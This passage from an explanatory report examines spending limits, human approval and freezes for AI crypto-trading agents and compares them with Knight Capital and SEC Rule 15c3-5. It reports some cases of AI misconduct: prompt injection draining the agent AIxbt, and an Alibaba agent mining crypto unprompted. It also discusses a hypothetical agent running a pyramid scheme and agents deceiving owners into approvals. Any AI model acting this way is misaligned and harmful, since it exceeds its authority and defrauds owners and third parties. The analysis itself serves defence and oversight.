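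A limit in token units does not depend on the reported price. If the owner allows 0.45 cbETH per trade, worth $990 at the true price, the agent cannot trade more than that even when the price is falsely reported as $1.12. The dollar value of the limit does change with the market, so if cbETH really rises to $4,400, the agent can move $1,980 per trade. An owner can require each trade to pass both a token limit and a dollar limit, so that the dollar limit still restricts trade size after a real rise and the token limit does so when the reported price is falsely low.

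If Cobo has no price for a token, it skips the dollar limit and lets the operation proceed if the other rules allow it. Cobo therefore recommends setting limits in token units for such tokens. Prices from Cobo's price service, described in its *Get coin prices*, can lag because the company updates them in the background, but it is unclear whether the dollar limits use that service.

A $500 cap would have blocked Lobstar Wilde's gift of 52 million memecoins only if the wallet had a price for the token. A cap of 60,000 tokens would have blocked it without a price and still let the agent give away the about 35,600 tokens it had bought.

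Cobo's basic token cap does not limit swaps that pay in cbETH, because for contract calls it counts only the blockchain's own currency, such as ether on Ethereum. The owner can limit approvals instead, since Uniswap cannot take more cbETH than the wallet has approved. If the rules allow at most ten approvals a day, each for at most 0.45 cbETH and only for Uniswap's contract, then Uniswap can take at most 4.5 cbETH a day, plus anything left from earlier approvals.

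Circle, the company that issues USDC, uses a similar method in its agent wallet. Its caps apply to the USDC and the euro-linked token EURC that an agent moves, and each approval counts at its full amount. The caps do not restrict which contracts the agent can call, so Circle advises owners to add an allowlist.

MetaMask estimates a wallet's daily outflow in dollars by simulating transactions. When a simulation fails, MetaMask advises owners to rely on their allowlists. The estimate also leaves out signed permissions, which are messages that let someone else take tokens from the wallet later. An agent could therefore sign away more than the daily limit without any of it counting toward that limit.

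### When the quote is already false

A minimum output protects the agent against price changes after it gets a quote, but not against a bad quote. In Cobo's guide, the quote comes from the pool where the agent is about to trade.

Suppose an attacker has just bought ether with 200,000 USDC in the pool from the first section, pushing the price from 2,000 to 2,420. The agent now asks what it would get for 20,000 USDC (for this example, its limits allow a trade of that size). The pool holds 909.1 ETH and 2,200,000 USDC, so the quote is:

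909.1 × 20,000 ÷ 2,220,000 = 8.19 ETH

The agent sets its minimum 1% lower, at 8.11 ETH, and the swap succeeds. The 8.19 ETH it receives are worth $16,380 on other markets, so the agent has lost about 18% despite its 1% slippage limit. The attacker then sells the ether back for a profit of about $3,485 before fees. The attacker takes a risk, because arbitrageurs may correct the price before the agent trades.

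The wallet could prevent the loss by comparing the quote with a price from a separate market and rejecting the swap if the two differ by more than, say, 3%. The model should not be able to waive this check. MetaMask lets an agent change the amount, slippage or token and retry when it cannot get a quote, so the model can loosen its own protection.

### Losses that the limits do not cover

All these limits apply to requests, so they cannot limit losses that occur without one. Suppose the agent buys $40,000 of one token on each of five days, within its daily cap. If the token's price halves on the sixth day, the owner loses $100,000 that day even if the agent makes no trades.

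The same can happen faster with leverage, which lets a trader hold a position larger than the money behind it. MetaMask, for example, says its agents can trade on the derivatives exchange Hyperliquid. If an agent deposits $10,000 there and opens a $50,000 position, a 20% fall in the position's value uses up the deposit. A daily cap limits how quickly the agent can move money to the exchange, but once several deposits have built up there, the agent can lose them all in one day.

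A Cobo marketing post about Hyperliquid gives example settings that include a maximum leverage of five times and a daily loss limit of $1,000. But Cobo's reference page for policies has no field for either. The standard rules on that page cover amounts, counts, addresses and the contents of requests, so something else would have to measure leverage and losses. An owner would need to know what that is before relying on the settings.

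Assets that arrive later can also raise the possible loss. If strangers send assets that double a vault's value, a 5% per-trade limit allows trades twice as large, while a fixed $10,000 limit stays the same. Cobo's allowlists can keep the agent from sending tokens the owner never listed, but those tokens can still lose value.

The limits also don't measure harm to other people. At Moonwell, people borrowed cbETH worth far more than their deposits and left the lending service with the loss. A wallet with a $100 spending cap would have allowed a $100 deposit to take out such a loan, and the borrowed tokens would have counted as money coming in.

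### Marino and Juels's argument

Marino and Juels (2025) are mainly concerned with harm to others. In their position paper, *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, they argue that agents with access to crypto can cause kinds of harm that agents with access to ordinary money cannot.

An AI agent may cause harm because it makes a mistake, a criminal misuses it, or it pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. Marino and Juels argue that blockchains make this harm worse. It can be unusually hard to stop because no bank can block or reverse a payment, and unusually hard to trace because addresses do not reveal who controls them. Agents can also recruit help unusually easily, because a smart contract can pay strangers automatically, so they need not trust whoever hired them.

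In one hypothetical scenario, an owner tells an agent to increase its crypto holdings however it sees fit, and the agent deploys a contract that runs a pyramid scheme. Nobody can delete the contract, the victims cannot find out who created it, and it keeps taking money even after the agent stops running. The agent could use the proceeds for a second contract that pays a bounty for a crime.

The paper's real cases are much smaller. One is Lobstar Wilde's mistaken gift. In another, an attacker used an injected command to take about $100,000 of ether from an agent called AIxbt. In the third, an agent that Alibaba researchers were developing started mining crypto without being told to. Only the Alibaba case involves an agent seeking crypto on its own, and none involves an agent deploying a harmful contract.

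Cobo's controls weaken the claim that nobody can stop such an agent. The company has to help sign each transaction, so it can block a payment much as a bank can. A strict allowlist should also keep the agent from deploying a new contract through that wallet. Cobo records every attempted operation, so the owner can trace the agent's actions. Marino and Juels accept that wallet companies can act as control points, and that the issuers of some dollar-linked tokens can freeze those tokens. In the example above, the agent's money is easier to freeze while it is in USDC than after it is converted to ether.

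The controls do much less about harm that has already happened. Cobo acknowledges that a pact cannot undo a transaction the agent made within its limits. If the rules let an agent deploy a pyramid scheme, freezing the agent would not shut down the contract. A spending cap would limit how much the agent put into a bounty, but not the damage done by whoever claimed it.

The controls are also optional. MetaMask's agent wallet has a setting called Beast Mode that removes the spending limit and the allowlists but keeps the scan for malicious transactions. Users who bring their own key get neither of MetaMask's trading modes. A criminal would presumably choose a wallet without limits. An agent that can run its own code could create such a wallet, but it would still need a source of money that its owner's wallet did not control.

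Marino and Juels call for research into spending limits, human signatures, reversible transactions and ways to shut down contracts that agents deploy. They want to apply these restrictions only to agents, so that other blockchain users will accept them. This conflicts with their point that outsiders often cannot tell whether an agent or a person controls an address. Commercial wallets already offer spending limits and human approval. Restrictions in the wallet avoid the problem because the provider knows it is serving an agent, but they cover only agents that use such wallets.

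The argument is therefore more convincing for agents outside these wallets, and for harm to third parties, than for an owner's losses inside a well-configured wallet. The claim that the harms are "categorically new" is harder to support, because human criminals already use irreversible payments and anonymous contracts. The paper responds that agents can operate at a much larger scale and can err or develop goals of their own, but its cases do not yet show this happening with harmful contracts.

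### The cost of waiting for a person

Requiring human approval can stop bad trades but can also delay good ones. Take the borrower from the first section, who owes 15,000 USDC against 10 ETH and faces liquidation if ETH falls below 1,875 USDC. When ETH reaches 1,900 USDC, the agent asks to repay 6,000 USDC, which would lower the liquidation price to 1,125 USDC. The repayment needs approval because it exceeds the $5,000 threshold, but the owner is asleep. If ETH falls to 1,850 USDC and a liquidator repays half the debt for a 5% bonus, the owner loses $375 that a prompt repayment would have saved.

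A late approval can also leave a swap with an outdated minimum output. Suppose the agent requests a purchase of ether with 10,000 USDC at a price of 2,000, with a minimum of 4.95 ETH. Three hours later, ether has fallen to 1,600 and the owner approves. The money should now buy about 6.25 ETH, but if the original request goes out unchanged, the minimum is still 4.95 ETH. A sandwich attacker could take up to 1.3 ETH, worth $2,080. If ether had risen to 2,200, the swap would fail. The agent should get a new quote after approval, especially since Uniswap's current swap function has no deadline.

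A cap can also delay an exit. Suppose the agent holds 100 ETH worth $200,000 and wants to sell it all, but the $40,000 daily cap applies to sales. If ether falls by 10% a day, selling takes five days and brings in about $167,400, which is about $32,600 less than the owner would have received by selling everything on the first day.

Owners can reduce these drawbacks by setting looser limits on protective actions than on risky ones. They could let the agent repay its own loans without approval, or sell approved tokens for USDC under a higher cap, while keeping strict limits on purchases and transfers. With Cobo, they would have to change the wallet's general limits as well as the pact, because the strictest rule applies. Under a higher selling cap, however, a false price could trigger a large sale.

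People may also approve requests without checking them. If an agent makes 360 trades a day and one in ten is above the threshold, the owner receives 36 requests a day. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of requests but let larger trades through without review. There appear to be no public figures on how often owners approve without checking, or how much they lose through delays.

Marino and Juels warn that an agent could try to deceive a person into approving. In Cobo's system, the agent writes the description that the owner reads. If the description is of a $200 weekly purchase but the attached limit allows $2,000 a day, Cobo enforces the $2,000 limit. Owners therefore need to read the limits as well as the description, and can change the limits before approving. When a wallet has no paired app, the owner's approval also depends on the model. The instructions in ClawHub's *Cobo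 Agentic Wallet* tell the model to ask for a "yes" in the conversation, which they describe as the only approval step.

### What happens after a pause

Cobo's *Freeze and revoke* describes both emergency controls as immediate, because Cobo rejects the agent's next request. But a transaction already waiting in the blockchain's queue may still settle, and earlier approvals and signed permissions remain valid until they expire or the owner cancels them.

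A pause also leaves open positions as they are. If the agent has borrowed against ether or opened a leveraged trade, the price can keep falling while the frozen agent is unable to repay the loan or close the trade. The owner has to do it, or arrange in advance for other software to do it. For example, a fixed-rule bot with its own access, and permission only to repay loans and close positions, could keep running while the trading agent is frozen.

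## The US market access rule and Knight Capital: controls on automated orders

The owner of a trading agent can choose whether to use a wallet's hard limits, but US stockbrokers must check orders before they reach a market. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, has required these checks since 2011. The rule was in force in August 2012, when a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital caused a loss of more than $460 million. Knight's software followed fixed rules and did not use a language model.

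### What Rule 15c3-5 requires

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). It covers brokers and dealers that trade securities directly on an exchange or an alternative trading system (a trading venue that is not a registered exchange), including those that let customers trade through their connection. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), such a firm must:

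- reject orders that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a total credit or capital limit set in advance
- reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier orders
- block orders that break trading rules, restrict access to approved people and accounts, and send surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades
- keep the financial checks under its own "direct and exclusive control"
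- review the whole system at least once a year and have its chief executive certify that it complies

The total limit, like the daily cap on an agent's wallet, stops a faulty program that sends many small orders that each pass the size check.

### One server out of eight

Knight accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to trading venues to fill it. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to an old function in the router called Power Peg.

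Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the router without retesting Power Peg, which would no longer stop when an order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange program that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly and the eighth ran Power Peg.

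Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, resulting in more than 4 million executions. Knight ended up with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The trading also distorted prices for other traders. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

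Knight's staff could have found the fault before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After trading began at 9:30, staff tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, so those servers began running Power Peg too.

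### Limits that could not stop an order

Knight had limits, but they were not connected to the router. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block any orders. Senior staff saw a large position building at the opening, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

Knight's final long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion. If they grew at a steady pace, they passed $2 million within the first second. Even a $200 million limit, if it could have stopped the router, would have done so after about 80 seconds, when the positions had reached 3% of their final size.

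The SEC also pointed to comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it, a check that needs no dollar limit. An agent's wallet could similarly compare each transfer with the task behind it. That check would have stopped Lobstar Wilde's transfer, which was far larger than the purchase behind it.

Before the rule took effect, Knight's compliance department had concluded that the firm met it. The department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate live quotes. The firm fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

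Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings on its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so Knight already had a much larger financial reason to prevent such an error. The case is weak evidence against pre-trade checks because the router ran without the ones the rule required. But it shows that a legal duty and an annual certificate can leave a firm unprotected if nobody tests the controls against a serious malfunction.

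### Who could check a DeFi trade

Each of the broker's main duties under the rule has a counterpart when an agent buys ether on Uniswap. The SEC faulted Knight for having no procedure to halt its router, although the rule does not list shutdown as a separate duty.

| Duty | Counterpart in DeFi | Who could perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | A cap on total spending and borrowing | The owner sets it, and the wallet provider or a vault enforces it. A lending protocol can also cap loans. |
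| Erroneous-order check | Rejecting an implausible price or size, or a repeated trade | The agent's developer, the wallet provider, the protocol, or a trading website if the agent uses one |
| Shutdown | Blocking new transactions and dealing with open positions | The owner or wallet provider, or the protocol if its contracts can pause |
| Annual review | Testing whether the limits would stop a faulty agent | The developer, wallet provider or protocol, each for its own software |

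Rule 15c3-5 requires pre-trade checks only from brokers and dealers with the kind of market access it covers. Other laws may apply to a company that provides a wallet or a website, and people can dispute whether a particular token is a security. But if an owner runs an agent at home with its own key, and the agent calls Uniswap's contract directly, the rule makes nobody responsible for checking the trade.

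The requirement for exclusive control is also stricter than the controls in some agent wallets. A broker cannot let a customer adjust the financial checks on the customer's own orders, whereas Cobo's wallet lets the model choose the minimum output for a swap. An owner can take the broker's role by preventing the agent from changing any important limit, but then the owner also has to do the annual review.

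### The case for duties on intermediaries

A broker is well placed to check orders because it handles them before they reach the market and can refuse to send them. A wallet provider that must help sign each transaction is in a similar position. The provider can also test a control once for thousands of customers, many of whom would not know how to.

Compulsory checks could also protect people other than an agent's owner. Owners have little financial reason to pay for controls that mainly protect strangers, such as the traders who got distorted prices during Knight's error or the depositors left with bad debt at Moonwell.

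The main objection is that a DeFi user does not need an intermediary. An exchange takes orders from its members or subscribers, so most investors have to go through a broker, but a public blockchain accepts a transaction from anyone who can sign it and pay the fee. If a law required trading websites to reject swaps priced more than 5% away from the wider market, an agent could bypass the check by calling the contract directly. An owner could also avoid a law aimed at wallet providers by moving the money to a wallet with an unrestricted key.

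Lawmakers could require the trading contract itself to run the check, so that no one calling the contract could avoid it. But the contract cannot distinguish an agent from a person, so the check would apply to everyone. Developers cannot change some existing contracts, and someone could publish a copy of the contract without the check.

A duty on intermediaries could not provide complete coverage, but it could still protect people who use them. Bankr itself executed the transfer from Grok's wallet, so a duty to check that the owner had authorized the payment could have prevented that loss. The same duty would not have helped Moonwell's borrowers, because the liquidators' operators had authorized those trades.

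### What regulators have said about agents

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has addressed agents most directly, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 2026), which sets out what it expects of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, the FCA is most concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. A regulated firm and its senior managers stay responsible for compliance even if another company supplied the AI.

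A business is not exempt from regulation because it is called a technology provider, according to CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog*. It may need authorization if, for example, its agent provides payment services or financial advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* reports that breaking the existing rules behind the guidance can lead to fines, bans or prosecution, though the guidance itself does not change the law.

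The guidance could affect DeFi where an agent's money reaches a regulated firm. The FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls, and what liabilities that could create. A company offering an agent wallet in the UK might also need authorization, depending on what the wallet does. Someone who uses their own agent to trade their own money through a smart contract is not obviously providing a service to anyone, so it is unclear which firm the guidance would apply to.

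Other UK statements also rely mostly on existing law. In *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, Poultney (2026) reports that four regulators hold organizations responsible for the agents they deploy. The FCA's chief executive told Parliament in October that the FCA was not yet asking for new powers over AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA's good-practice document from the same month creates no new regulatory expectations (Mondaq, *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services*, 2026).

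That approach may not last. The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes a speech warning that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that a person probably can't oversee every action. The FCA plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

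Orrick's *CFTC chairman directs staff to explore crypto asset market structure rules* (2026) describes the CLARITY Act, a US bill that would create a legal framework for digital assets. The chairman of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives, was concerned that the bill might remain stalled in Congress and told staff to explore rules under the agency's existing powers. As of August 2026, neither effort had produced binding duties for trading agents.

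The EU's AI Act is binding and more detailed than the UK's approach, according to the law firm Travers Smith in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) reported that the act had created uncertainty about how the EU would treat agents in finance. The EU has separate laws for investment firms (MiFID II) and crypto services (MiCA), which may matter more to a company that runs trading agents.

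| Measure | Status | Reach into DeFi |
|---|---|---|
| US Rule 15c3-5 | Binding law | Only brokers and dealers with access to the securities markets it covers |
| US CLARITY Act | Bill, as of August 2026 | Not settled |
| CFTC crypto rules | Staff exploring options, as of August 2026 | Not settled |
| UK guidance on agents | Guidance on existing law | Businesses that provide regulated services |
| UK framework for agentic finance | Planned | Not settled |
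| EU AI Act | Binding law | Uncertain |

### Who pays when an agent makes a bad trade

Three US services that let retail customers trade through AI place the risk of investment decisions on the customer, according to a review of their disclosures in Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026). Robinhood customers bear all the risk of trades by agents they connect, and the company does not control, supervise or audit those agents. Public makes customers solely responsible for deciding whether a strategy suits them and for checking the instructions before they activate an agent. Composer, the service listed for SoFi, says the investor makes the final decision on every trade.

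These terms do not remove a broker's duties under Rule 15c3-5. A broker with market access must still check orders from an agent it does not supervise. But the rule's financial checks are meant to limit the broker's own exposure, so an order can pass all of them and still be a bad investment for the customer.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a brokerage fails and customers' assets are missing. According to Finder, this protection does not apply if an AI agent trading through a solvent broker buys a share that then crashes or makes a trade the customer did not intend.

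UK platforms may find it harder to leave all the risk with customers, because the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, and a co-author advise platforms to define in their terms what a customer's agent may do and where liability lies. They also ask whether supporting a particular agent implies approval of it, which could expose the platform if the agent fails. A platform that charges per trade also has a conflict of interest, since it may earn more from an agent that trades day and night.

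The brokerage disclosures do not show how a DeFi wallet's terms would divide a loss, so an owner would need to check whether those terms distinguish a bad decision by the agent from a failure of the provider's own controls. If Cobo signed a $50,000 trade despite a $10,000 cap, the owner would have a different complaint from someone whose agent lost $10,000 within the cap. Aave's refunds and Bankr's promise to reimburse users were voluntary, so they do not show that another service would have to pay.
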